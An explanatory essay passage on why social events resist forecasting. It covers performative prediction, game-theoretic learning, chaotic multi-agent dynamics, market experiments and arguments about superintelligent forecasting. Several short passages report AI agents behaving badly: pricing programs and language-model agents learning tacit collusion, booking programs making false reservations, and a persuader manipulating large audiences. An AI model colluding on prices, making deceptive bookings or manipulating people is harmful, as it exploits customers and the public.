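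Sometimes any of several different forecasts would come true if announced. If voters favor whichever candidate is ahead, a forecast that a candidate will get 40% of the vote might produce 40%, and a forecast of 60% might produce 60%. The pollsters then partly decide the election, and an outsider who wants to predict the result has to predict what they will announce.

### Reactions that jump

The proof fails if people react suddenly at a threshold. For example, a government might release emergency grain whenever forecasters announce a more than 50% chance of a shortage. If the chance is 80% without the extra grain and 20% with it, any announcement up to 50% is too low and any announcement above 50% is too high. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including Henshel (1995), think smooth reactions are so unrealistic that the theorem hardly ever applies.

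Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, offers a way round this. The forecaster can choose at random between announcing 50% and 50.1%. Shortages then happen about half the time, and the forecasts average about 50%. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who can randomise can reach this kind of agreement however people react, even without knowing the reaction beforehand. One suitable algorithm gives more weight to past errors made on similar forecasts, and announces the number at which the weighted errors cancel out. The guaranteed limit on the error falls with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes four times as many.

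Forecasts can pass Perdomo's tests and still be uninformative. In the grain example, a shortage follows 80% of the forecasts that give it a 50% chance and 20% of those that give it a 50.1% chance. These forecasts pass only because the tests barely distinguish between 50% and 50.1%. Someone who kept separate records for the two numbers would find both badly wrong, and neither would help a family decide whether to store food.

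### Policies that change the pattern

Governments can cause the same problem by acting on a forecast, even if they don't publish it. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976. A statistical model describes how people behaved under past policies. If a government uses the model to choose a new policy, that policy changes people's expectations, which changes the behaviour that the model describes.

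One of Lucas's examples was the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version,

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. Unexpected inflation makes workers cheaper to employ, so firms hire more of them. If people have always expected inflation of 2%, past data will show that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government that reads this as a permanent rule might raise inflation to 6% and forecast unemployment of 4%. Once people expect 6%, they ask for higher wages and unemployment returns to 6%. The government now has more inflation and no extra jobs.

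More data from the years of 2% inflation would not have prevented the mistake. Lucas wanted economists' models to derive people's behaviour from their goals and constraints, which he expected to stay the same when policy changed. A more capable forecaster should be better at this, because it takes reasoning about situations nobody has observed. But she would still have to guess how quickly people notice a new policy and whether they believe it will last.

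Economists who followed Lucas usually assumed that people's expectations match the predictions of the economist's own model. John Muth had proposed this idea, called rational expectations, in 1961, building on the 1954 proofs that a public forecast can come true even though people react to it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* notes that Modigliani and Simon both disliked the idea, though it built on their proofs. The proofs show that such a forecast can exist, which is a much weaker claim than that everyone already holds it.

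### Stable and optimal predictions

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues brought the problem into machine learning, where engineers had usually assumed that a model does not affect the data it will be used on. They distinguished two kinds of good prediction. A stable prediction has the smallest possible error on the data that appear after its release. An optimal prediction has the smallest error when every possible prediction is judged on the data it would itself produce.

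The formula for the expected Brier score shows why these can differ. If the true chance, q, depends on the announced probability, p, the expected score becomes

(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p))

The forecaster can now change the second term, which used to be irreducible. Suppose a weak bank has a 10% chance of failing if a respected forecaster announces a 0% chance. Each percentage point she adds to her forecast raises the actual chance by 0.8 points, because worried customers withdraw their money.

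| Announced chance of failure | True chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only stable forecast is 50%. It is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and it has the worst score in the table. A forecaster who cared only about her score would announce 0% or 100%, and she would have no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it.

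Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well in such a system. A forecaster can learn the current pattern, or she can steer people towards one that is easier to predict, as Hübler and Pines's program pushed its chaotic system onto a regular path. They compare stable predictions to echo chambers, because the resulting data never contradict the forecaster. A forecaster who announces 50% sees half of such banks fail and has no reason to doubt her forecast. Perdomo proves that forecasts can satisfy all of his calibration tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes and score as badly as any forecast could.

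### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results. If a model has changed those results, retraining changes them again. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that this process converges on a single stable prediction if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ is how sharply the model's loss (its measure of error) rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β is how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of that loss. When the condition holds, the distance from the stable prediction shrinks by a factor of at least γ/(εβ) every round. For a model that predicts an average by minimising squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is only that people respond by less than one point to each one-point change in the forecast.

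The turnout example meets this condition because turnout changes by only 0.5 points for each point of change in the forecast. Pollsters who begin with 60% and then announce the previous result at each election will be within about 0.1 points of the stable forecast after five corrections. But if turnout fell by 1.2 points for each point added to the forecast, announcing 60% would produce a turnout of 48%. Announcing 48% would produce 62.4%, and announcing that would produce about 45%. A forecast of 54.5% would still be self-fulfilling, but the pollsters would move further from it each time. They could reach it quickly by moving only halfway from their old forecast towards the new result at each election.

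Convergence can also make outcomes worse. If the bank forecaster first announces a failure rate of 0% and then keeps announcing the rate she has just observed, her forecasts will rise to 10%, 18%, 24.4%, and eventually approach 50%. Each correction makes her better calibrated, but the banks become more likely to fail and their failures harder to predict.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction. But people who feel misled by a forecaster may stop listening, and people who learn how she makes her forecasts may try to influence the forecasts. When that happens, she also has to predict how people will react.

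### Two players who predict each other

Morgenstern illustrated this problem with Sherlock Holmes, who boards a train from London to Dover with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can get out early at Canterbury or stay on to Dover. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get out at Canterbury. But Moriarty can anticipate this, Holmes can anticipate that Moriarty will, and so on without end.

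In 1944 Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann answered that both men should choose at random. Given the values they assigned to capture and escape, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get out at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing only his own, even if he knows the other's probabilities.

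Two geniuses who play this way are almost as unpredictable to each other as a coin toss. The best possible forecast gives Moriarty a 60% chance of going to Dover, and its expected Brier score is 0.24. Greater intelligence can't lower that score, because Moriarty chooses at random on purpose. A less capable Moriarty who always went to Dover would be easy to predict.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution assumes that both players know the game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, asked whether players who play each other repeatedly could learn to predict each other from experience. In their model, each player knows her own payoffs and starts with beliefs about what the other would do after every possible sequence of moves. She chooses the best response to those beliefs and updates them after each round. If neither player's beliefs rule out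 anything that can happen, both eventually forecast the rest of the game almost perfectly, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

The condition holds, for example, if each player gives the other's true plan some probability above zero, however small. A standard bound on this kind of learning gives an idea of how little is enough. Let g be the probability that a player initially gives to her opponent's true plan, and let him choose between two moves. Over the whole game, however long, the squared gaps between her forecasts and the true probabilities add up to an average of no more than

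½ × ln(1/g)

If g is one in a million, the total is at most 6.9, so on average she can be wrong by 20 percentage points or more in at most about 170 rounds. If g is one in a thousand, the limit is about 86 rounds. Better initial judgement therefore speeds up learning, but making g a thousand times larger only halves the limit.

### Why rational players may never learn

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is difficult to meet because both players have to satisfy it at once. Each player's actual plan depends on her beliefs about the other player, so she may choose a plan that the other thought impossible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found games in which rational players cannot avoid this kind of failure.

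In a simple game, two players each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Each also has small preferences, fixed before the first round, that the other doesn't know. Ann might like showing heads slightly less than tails, so that she is indifferent only if Ben's chance of showing heads is exactly 51.3%. If she forecasts any other chance, one side is better for her, and because she is perfectly rational, she is certain to show it.

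If Ben learns to predict which side Ann will show, he beats her every time. Ann notices, updates her forecast of Ben and changes her move, which makes his prediction wrong. They could escape this loop only if Ben showed heads exactly 51.3% of the time and Ann mixed her moves with the exact probability that made Ben indifferent. Neither knows the other's number or has any reason to aim for it. Foster and Young write that the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one "a positive fraction of the time". Their abstract says this holds for the players "no matter what learning rule they use", so a cleverer rule would not help.

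The result requires that players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, learn only from each other's moves, and always choose the best response, even if it is only slightly better. The players' interests must also conflict. Two drivers who want to pass each other safely can quickly learn to keep to the same side of the road, because a correct prediction gives neither of them a reason to change. Foster and Young themselves showed in 2003 that players who are only almost rational, and who test and replace their theories of each other, can learn to predict each other well most of the time.

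An observer who knew Ann's and Ben's payoffs and learning rules could forecast every round of their game, because Ann's preferences and beliefs fully determine her choice. The same observer couldn't forecast Moriarty's choice, which is random. Ben can't reduce his own error because he can't obtain Ann's payoffs.

Most learners in real life are less than perfectly rational. Vidal and Durfee (2003), in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, model programs that simply try to correct their mistakes. When one program changes its behaviour, the right action for the others may change as well, so each program is chasing a moving target. For a program that has two possible actions and never abandons a correct one, their equations reduce to

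next error = v + (1 − 2v)(1 − l) × error

where error is the probability of choosing the wrong action, l is the chance of correcting a mistake, and v is the chance that the right action changes before the next round. Even a perfect learner, with l equal to 1, is wrong with probability v, because it has learned what would have been right last time.

The right action changes because other programs are correcting their own mistakes. Let there be n identical rivals, and let each change by a rival alter the right action with probability I. When errors are rare, v is roughly n × I × l × error, and the equation becomes

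next error ≈ error × (1 − l(1 − nI))

Errors then die out only if nI is less than 1. If I is 0.1, they die out when each program has up to nine rivals. With eleven, a few small mistakes will set off more mistakes than the programs correct. The learning rate, l, does not affect this threshold, but faster learning makes errors shrink faster below it and grow faster above it.

### How often learning becomes chaotic

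Two players who adapt to each other can keep adjusting endlessly, even in a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game*, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer (2002) simulated two players who learned the game by using moves more often if they had done well. When a tie was worth nothing to either player, the frequencies of the moves followed regular patterns. When a tie slightly benefited one player at the other's expense, some starting points still led to regular patterns, but others led to chaos.

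In the chaotic case, an observer can't forecast the frequencies far ahead but can still easily predict the long-run average, because each player uses each move about a third of the time.

In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Farmer studied games too complicated for players to analyse. Each player had 50 moves, with payoffs drawn at random. The players scored every move by how well it would have done, gave older results less weight, and chose high-scoring moves more often. Galla and Farmer varied how quickly the players forgot and how far one player's gain was the other's loss.

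When players forgot quickly, their play usually settled on a single pattern. When they had long memories and similar interests, it settled on one of a huge number of possible patterns, depending on where they started. When they had long memories and opposed interests, play often cycled or became chaotic instead of settling. Some of the chaos had so many independent directions of movement that it looked random. Longer memory, which normally helps a forecaster, made these players harder to forecast.

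James Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) extended the analysis to more players in *The Prevalence of Chaotic Dynamics in Games with Many Players*. For games with very many moves, they calculated the range of settings in which learning settles down. This range shrinks to zero as the number of players goes to infinity. They concluded that chaos and similar behaviour are the norm in complicated games with many players.

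The conclusion depends on what counts as a typical game. The payoffs here were random, but real markets have structure that can help players settle on stable strategies. For example, a shop that cuts its prices will nearly always sell more. The simulated players also reacted to past payoffs and did not try to predict their opponents' next moves. A player who recognised a cycle could have exploited it and perhaps ended it. This objection is stronger for rock-paper-scissors than for the games with 50 moves, where chaos leaves few patterns simple enough to recognise.

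Foresight can make a group less stable. In *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, simulated agents competed for a resource by acting on their predictions of the future. Even a little foresight made the group unlikely to settle down. When a few agents with foresight competed against many that simply moved towards more of the resource, those with foresight did better, and they gained more by looking further ahead. But when most of their rivals could also predict, the agents that looked further ahead obtained less. This is a single model in which the agents' interests conflict strongly, though the paper predicts similar instability in other systems of that kind.

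### When a stronger optimiser undermines itself

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, apply these ideas to very capable AI. They call an AI system solipsistic if its developers train and test it as though the world will not react to it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that most developers do this by training models on fixed collections of text and evaluating them on fixed tests. The paper opens with an imagined San Francisco in 2027, where rival booking programs reserve tables they may not need, restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty even though the restaurants are officially full.

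The paper defines endogenous non-stationarity as a change in the system that happens because other agents respond to the AI's behaviour. The resulting loss of performance is the train-test-deploy gap:

gap = performance on past data − performance after release

A program is self-undermining when a change that improves its performance on past data makes its performance after release worse. The proof separates the effect of such a change into two parts:

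change after release = direct gain + effect of the others' reactions

The direct gain is what the program would get if nobody reacted. If the reactions harm the program enough to outweigh this gain, further training on past data does damage.

Some invented numbers for the booking program show how this works. In past data, each false booking earned $10. After the program's release, every false booking leads restaurants to overbook a little more, which lowers the value of all false bookings by 10 cents. With b bookings a night, the program earns

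b × (10 − 0.1b)

Based on past data, 100 bookings should earn $1,000, but in practice they earn nothing. Above 50 bookings, each extra one raises the program's score on past data but lowers its real earnings. If the program retrained on its failure, it would stop making false bookings, and the restaurants would stop overbooking. Retraining on the new data would then make false bookings look profitable again.

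Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the harm from these reactions will grow with a system's capability, because a more capable system exploits a pattern more thoroughly and so gives others a stronger reason to adapt. This is plausible, and the fading of published stock market patterns fits it, but their proof doesn't establish it. Capability does not appear in the proof, which assumes that the reactions are both harmful and large. Reactions can also help, as when drivers follow a navigation program's advice and spread out over several roads, which may make its next predictions more accurate.

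### Can a forecaster model the reactions?

One reply is that a superintelligence would also predict the reactions. This holds in the booking example, where a program that knew the formula would make 50 false bookings and earn $250 a night. It would no longer undermine itself, because it would be maximising its real earnings instead of its score on past data.

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why prediction may fail in practice. The first is novelty, since there are no data on how people will respond to a system that has never existed. The booking program could partly overcome this problem by adding ten bookings a night and stopping when its earnings fell. Perdomo's algorithm also learns from reactions as they happen. But small trials are a poor guide to reactions that come suddenly or are hard to reverse. For example, restaurants might tolerate 40 false bookings and then ban all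 booking programs at 45.

Their next reason is reflexivity, meaning people may react to being predicted. If restaurants knew that the program was testing them, they could overbook heavily at first to teach it that even ten false bookings aren't worth making. The program would then need to predict opponents who were predicting it, as Holmes and Moriarty did. More skill still helps against much weaker opponents, but equally capable ones can randomise, or keep changing as Ann and Ben do.

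They also point out that the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast for anyone to model every participant. This matters less if a forecaster needs only the total reaction. The booking program only has to predict how far the value of a booking will fall, not what each restaurant will do. It would need more detail if the restaurants influenced one another, because a few of them could then start a general ban.

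Trivedi and colleagues add that even a perfect predictor would lack the legitimacy to impose outcomes on people who had no say in them. This argument is about whether anyone should act on such predictions, not how accurate they could be.

In the booking example, rivals matter more than any of this. If two programs both know the formula and allow for each other, each makes about 33 false bookings and earns $111. If ten programs do so, each makes about nine and earns roughly $8. Together the ten earn $83, a third of what one program could earn alone, so modelling the reactions does not protect their profits from competition. But if all ten keep to this equilibrium, an outsider can forecast their bookings almost exactly. Competition can therefore remove most of the profit from exploiting a pattern while the programs' behaviour remains easy to predict.

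## When more agents make a system easier to predict

Adding players makes the minority game less predictable and makes learning in games chaotic more often. But a large group can also be much easier to forecast than any of its members. An electricity company can closely predict how much power a city will use in an evening, even though it can't tell when any one family will boil a kettle.

### Averaging and its limits

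Suppose that each of N traders has a 50% chance of buying one share tomorrow, independently of the others. The expected number of buyers is N/2, and the actual number typically differs from it by √N/2. Relative to the expected number, the typical error is therefore

1/√N

With 100 traders, a forecast of 50 buyers is typically off by 5, or 10%. With 10,000 traders, a forecast of 5,000 buyers is typically off by 50, or 1%, even if the forecaster has no insight into any particular trader.

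As in the earlier example of a million voters, adding people soon stops helping if their choices are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of ρ between any two traders, the typical error becomes

√(1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ)

This never falls below √ρ.

| Traders | Error if independent | Error if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

A forecaster can sometimes reduce her error below the 10% floor. If the traders move together because of one news report, a forecaster who has read it can account for its effect, and with 10,000 traders her error falls back to about 1%. In a large group, individual differences cancel out, so the forecaster's main task is to find the shared causes.

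Averaging also fails when a few members are very large. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, estimates that a firm's productivity typically varies by 12% a year. In an economy of a million equal and independent firms, total output would then vary by only 0.012%, far less than the 1% or so that economists observe. For firms of different sizes, the calculation is

variation in the total = 12% × h

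where h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares of the economy. In the United States h was 5.3% in 2008, which gives 0.63%. By this measure, millions of American firms average out only as well as about 356 equal ones would.

Adding firms does little to reduce the variation in total output when a few firms are much larger than the rest. In roughly the American pattern, the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third is a third of the size, and so on. The variation then falls in proportion to 1/ln N, where N is the number of firms. Going from 10,000 firms to a million reduces it by a third, compared with nine tenths if all firms were the same size. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* reaches a similar conclusion about industries, whose separate shocks don't cancel out when some industries are much more important suppliers than others.

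Large firms make total output less steady, but a forecaster can follow 100 of them individually, which would be impossible with a million firms. Gabaix found that shocks specific to the 100 largest US firms explained about a third of the variation in economic growth.

### Random traders in an orderly market

Market rules can also make a total predictable, even when the traders behave almost at random. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many reports blamed on computer programs, the economist Shyam Sunder began teaching a course on program trading. He recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) that his students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line program that named prices at random.

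*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared such programs with people. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good. Each buyer had a private value for every unit, each seller had a private cost, and traders profited from the difference between that figure and the price. Anyone could announce a bid or an offer at any time, and a trade took place when a bid and an offer met. The programs that bought made random bids up to their value, and those that sold asked random prices from their cost up to 200. The programs had no memory or strategy, but they never offered to trade at a loss.

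Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' combined profit as a share of the largest possible. In *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Ladley (2012) reports that human traders and random programs that could not trade at a loss both reached about 99%. Random programs that could trade at a loss reached about 90% or less. In Sunder's classroom market, supply and demand implied a price between $82 and $86, and the prices of the programs that could not trade at a loss ended up near that range.

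Brewer, Huang and colleagues (1999), in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, explain how prices can approach the predicted one without anyone aiming for it. In their example, the buyer who values a unit most would pay up to 140 and the lowest-cost seller can supply one for 30, so the first trade can happen at almost any price in between. These two are the most likely to trade because they can agree on the widest range of prices. They then leave, and the remaining traders have a narrower range. If everyone leaves in order, the last buyer values a unit at 65 and the last seller has a cost of 55, so their price must fall between the two, close to the predicted one.

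Brewer and colleagues then removed this effect. Whenever a trader used a value or cost in a trade, they immediately gave it to another trader, so the market never ran out of buyers with high values or sellers with low costs. Prices still converged when people traded, but not when the random programs did.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converged even in the original version. Prices typically varied by 8.53 within a period in markets of random traders, compared with 1.70 in markets of people, and the swings began again every period. They also object that the ban on losses is not a market rule, because an exchange doesn't know what a good is worth to a buyer and so can't stop her from bidding more than that. Ladley cites Cliff and Bruten, who found that random traders resemble people only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical.

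These criticisms do not overturn the result for combined profit, but they count strongly against any claim that traders' intelligence makes no difference to prices. When Gjerstad and Shachat used a program that learned which bids and offers others accepted, prices varied by only 1.74. Smarter traders made each price about five times easier to predict, because what they learned drew them all towards the same value.

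Random-trader models have also had some success with real data. According to Ladley, one by Farmer and colleagues explained 96% of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices in data from the London Stock Exchange, and 76% of the variation in how quickly prices wander. A trader can use such a model to estimate how far a price is likely to move, but not in which direction.

### People who want others to predict them

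Two of the most important rules in Gode and Sunder's markets are that traders must honour their bids and that the best price goes first. Sunder reports that these rules together raise the lowest expected efficiency from zero to 75%. Binding promises also make people easier to predict outside auctions.

Suppose a farmer promises to sell a miller his grain at $210 a tonne. By harvest, the market price is equally likely to be $180 or $240. If the promise isn't binding, he sells elsewhere whenever the price is $240, so the best forecast is a 50% chance that he delivers. A contract that makes him pay for the miller's loss removes his reason to sell elsewhere. If he then delivers 98% of the time, the lowest expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The farmer signs because the contract also protects him from the $180 price. He and the miller both gain from being predictable to each other, unlike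 Holmes and Moriarty, who each lost if the other predicted him.

Laws also make strangers easier to predict. A driver can pass hundreds of oncoming cars at speed because everyone wants other drivers to know which side of the road they will keep to.

Central banks announce their intentions for a similar reason. Families and firms borrow according to the interest rates they expect, so a central bank that wants to encourage borrowing benefits if they correctly expect low rates. In August 2011 the Fed said that it would probably keep its rate near zero until at least mid-2013, and it did. Such guidance can prevent many small surprises, but a rare large one is still possible. In 2021 Australia's central bank repeatedly said that it did not expect to raise its rate before 2024. Inflation then jumped, and the bank raised the rate in May 2022. Borrowers who had relied on the guidance probably predicted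 rates less accurately than they would have without it.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Competing programs can also settle into predictable behaviour without any contract. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations of rival firms whose programs set prices by trial and error. The programs could see recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. When the researchers made one program undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The effect weakened with more firms but did not disappear.

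In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on large language models also quickly reached such prices. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this failure collusion, which it defines as cooperation where we want agents to compete. A price that both firms keep steady is easier to forecast than one that changes with every round of competition, but customers pay more when firms collude.

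### Bubbles among language models

Language models have produced less orderly results when they trade assets. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a well-known experiment with people, using 15 language models in place of the human players. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. The price depended on their own forecasts:

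price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the dividends are worth. If everyone keeps forecasting 100, the price is 98.1, and they still earn about 93% of the maximum. A shared forecast almost comes true here, whereas at El Farol it makes itself wrong. Agents who expect a price to keep rising therefore help to push it up.

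When all six agents used the same model, the outcome was nearly always the same from run to run. Four models produced a bubble every time, with prices above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Three kept prices at or near 60, and seven had no bubbles but made other errors. Only Qwen3-32B varied, with bubbles in 40% of its runs. Five of six groups of human players had produced bubbles. A market that has a bubble in every run is volatile, but anyone who has seen a few runs can predict the bubble.

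Saxena and colleagues suggest that moderately capable agents are the most likely to cause bubbles, because the weakest can't extend a trend aggressively enough and the strongest work out that the asset is worth 60. One model, Qwen3-14B, formed bubbles when it could reason before answering but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off. An exception to the pattern is o3, one of the more capable models, which formed a bubble in every run.

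They then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Two of these models had always formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, and the other four never had. The mixed market formed bubbles in 26 of the 50 runs, so a forecaster who knew exactly how each model behaved among its own copies could hardly have predicted them better than a coin toss. Watching the first half of a run would not have made the prediction reliable either, because in six runs the market was fairly calm for 25 periods before its bubble formed.

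This is partly because the models adapted to one another. If the two models that forecast 60 among their own copies had kept doing so, the price could not have risen above roughly 655, but it did. The researchers also placed a single agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. In that position, both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini tried to work out what the others would forecast, and it predicted them better than GPT-5 Mini did. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini, but it made the market's swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. Even Gemini earned far less than the 1,300 points it would have got for perfect forecasts.

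Earlier experiments suggested that language models would calm markets. Saxena and colleagues report that *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found older models less likely than people to form bubbles. The difference may come partly from testing only one kind of agent at a time. It is also uncertain how far the new results apply to the best models of late 2026, because all 15 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

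In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had language models place buy and sell orders in markets of either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. The agents based their forecasts too heavily on recent price changes, and they tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen. An imbalance between bids and offers predicted the next price movement, as it does in human markets. Telling the agents to avoid particular biases made bubbles smaller, and giving them the opposite instructions made bubbles larger. Averaging across agents cannot remove the effect of instructions they all share, but whoever writes those instructions can use them to steady the market.

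### Similar agents that fail together

Suppose 1,000 AI agents manage savings for different customers, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of news and selling everything. If their mistakes are independent, about ten agents will sell, give or take three, and the market will barely move. If they all run on the same model and always react alike, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will sell and a 99% chance that none will. Testing a single agent could not distinguish these cases, because its chance of selling is 1% in both.

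If five different models run 200 agents each and fail independently, the chance that at least 200 agents sell together rises to 4.9%, but the chance that all 1,000 do falls almost to zero. In practice, copies of a model do not always act alike. Saxena and colleagues found that copies of the same model made different forecasts for every model except Gemini-3-Flash. But even slightly correlated mistakes would not average out. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among the risks of using many similar agents.

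Agents can fail together even if they don't share a model. On 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. The futures fell by about 5% within minutes. The exchange's safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

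In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues reported that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. Someone who had studied these traders over the previous days could have predicted how they would behave but still missed the crash, because it came from the way their rules interacted with the seller's. People had no time to notice this feedback loop and step in. A five-second pause interrupted it, which suggests that simple rules can limit such failures even when nobody can forecast them.

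### Ten thousand electric cars

Whether adding agents makes a system easier to predict depends on several conditions. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 electric cars, each with a 20% chance of charging at nine in the evening. If the owners decide independently, the power company can expect 2,000 cars to be charging, give or take 40, an error of 2%. Adding more cars would reduce the percentage error in the total, but it wouldn't help the company predict whether a particular car will be charging.

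If every owner uses an AI agent to find the cheapest hour, and the agents run on similar software and see the same prices, they may all choose two in the morning. The company can plan for that if it knows how the software works, but a small change in the software could move all 10,000 cars to another hour at once.

Predictability also depends on how quickly the agents adapt. Suppose that only two hours are cheap, and that whichever was more crowded last night costs more tonight. If every agent in the crowded hour moves, the whole load jumps back and forth between the two hours. If only a tenth of them move each night, the number of cars in each hour stays within about 260 of an even split. The company could forecast even the large jumps after seeing a few, but so could the agents, who would then face the El Farol bar problem.

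The company could instead offer a discount to owners who book an hour in advance and keep to their booking. Most would probably accept, since they lose nothing when the company knows their plans. The company could then forecast the load almost exactly. A hedge fund would need a far larger payment to announce its trades a day early, because rivals would buy first and raise the price it had to pay.

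## What the limits imply for superintelligent forecasting

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People often conflate three claims about it. The forecasting claim is that it would predict social events, such as a rival hedge fund's trades, far better than people can. The planning claim is that it could carry out long plans that depend on such predictions. The dependence claim is that it would be powerful or dangerous only if it could predict that well. Each can be true or false without the others. For example, a system that forecast elections no better than a good pollster might still be dangerous because it could write computer viruses that nobody could stop.

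### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson's *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) uses three games to show that the room for improvement above human skill depends on the task. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because the child can always force a draw. In chess, computers have been better than the best people since 1997. In pinball, no player of any kind can plan beyond a few bounces. Heninger and Johnson argue that predicting people is partly like pinball, because neurons can also behave chaotically.

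According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting a chaotic neuron typically grow at least 2.7-fold every second. It concludes that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original after about a second. By the horizon law, a copy accurate to one part in a million might match the original for up to 14 seconds, which makes little practical difference. AI Impacts uses this to argue against stories in which a confined AI says something that changes a person's tone of voice and starts a chain of events ending in human extinction, because no intelligence could foresee such a chain.

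The argument is much weaker against ordinary predictions. A commuter's neurons may be unpredictable from one second to the next, but we can still predict that she will probably catch her usual train tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts this, since some brain activity isn't chaotic and chaotic activity can have stable averages. Nobody has shown that a person's important choices are chaotic, so the low ceiling on predicting them is only a plausible guess.

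If an AI could predict a particular person's decisions weeks ahead much better than her friends could, that would be strong evidence against that guess. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, cites programs that inferred people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did. But personality changes slowly, so inferring it is more like predicting how someone generally behaves than predicting a particular decision.

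Heninger and Johnson also suggest that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate. Unpredictability does make it harder to control one person precisely, but a persuader with a large audience doesn't need such control. A message that raises the share of readers who take some action from 10% to 12% gains about 20,000 people in an audience of a million, even if the persuader can't predict which ones.

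### The AI chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the fully AI company to have little or no advantage. A company can test a ten-year strategy only by carrying it out, whereas an engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. They argue that the world becomes so unpredictable over such long periods that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

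Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the average scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored 7.4, economists 7.0, and lawyers and judges 6.8, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs that involve long-range decisions. If intelligence were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the most intelligent 0.1% of the population, and companies that pay chief executives so much could afford to hire cleverer ones.

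The same figures also support the opposite conclusion. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees scored 5.8 and those with 25 to 249 scored 6.2, so chief executives' scores rise with company size, although larger companies presumably need longer plans that involve more people. AI Impacts notes that leaders may also need charisma. If few people have both charisma and high intelligence, boards will accept somewhat lower test scores even where intelligence is valuable. The Swedish data, like the data on forecasting volunteers, cover only the human range of intelligence.

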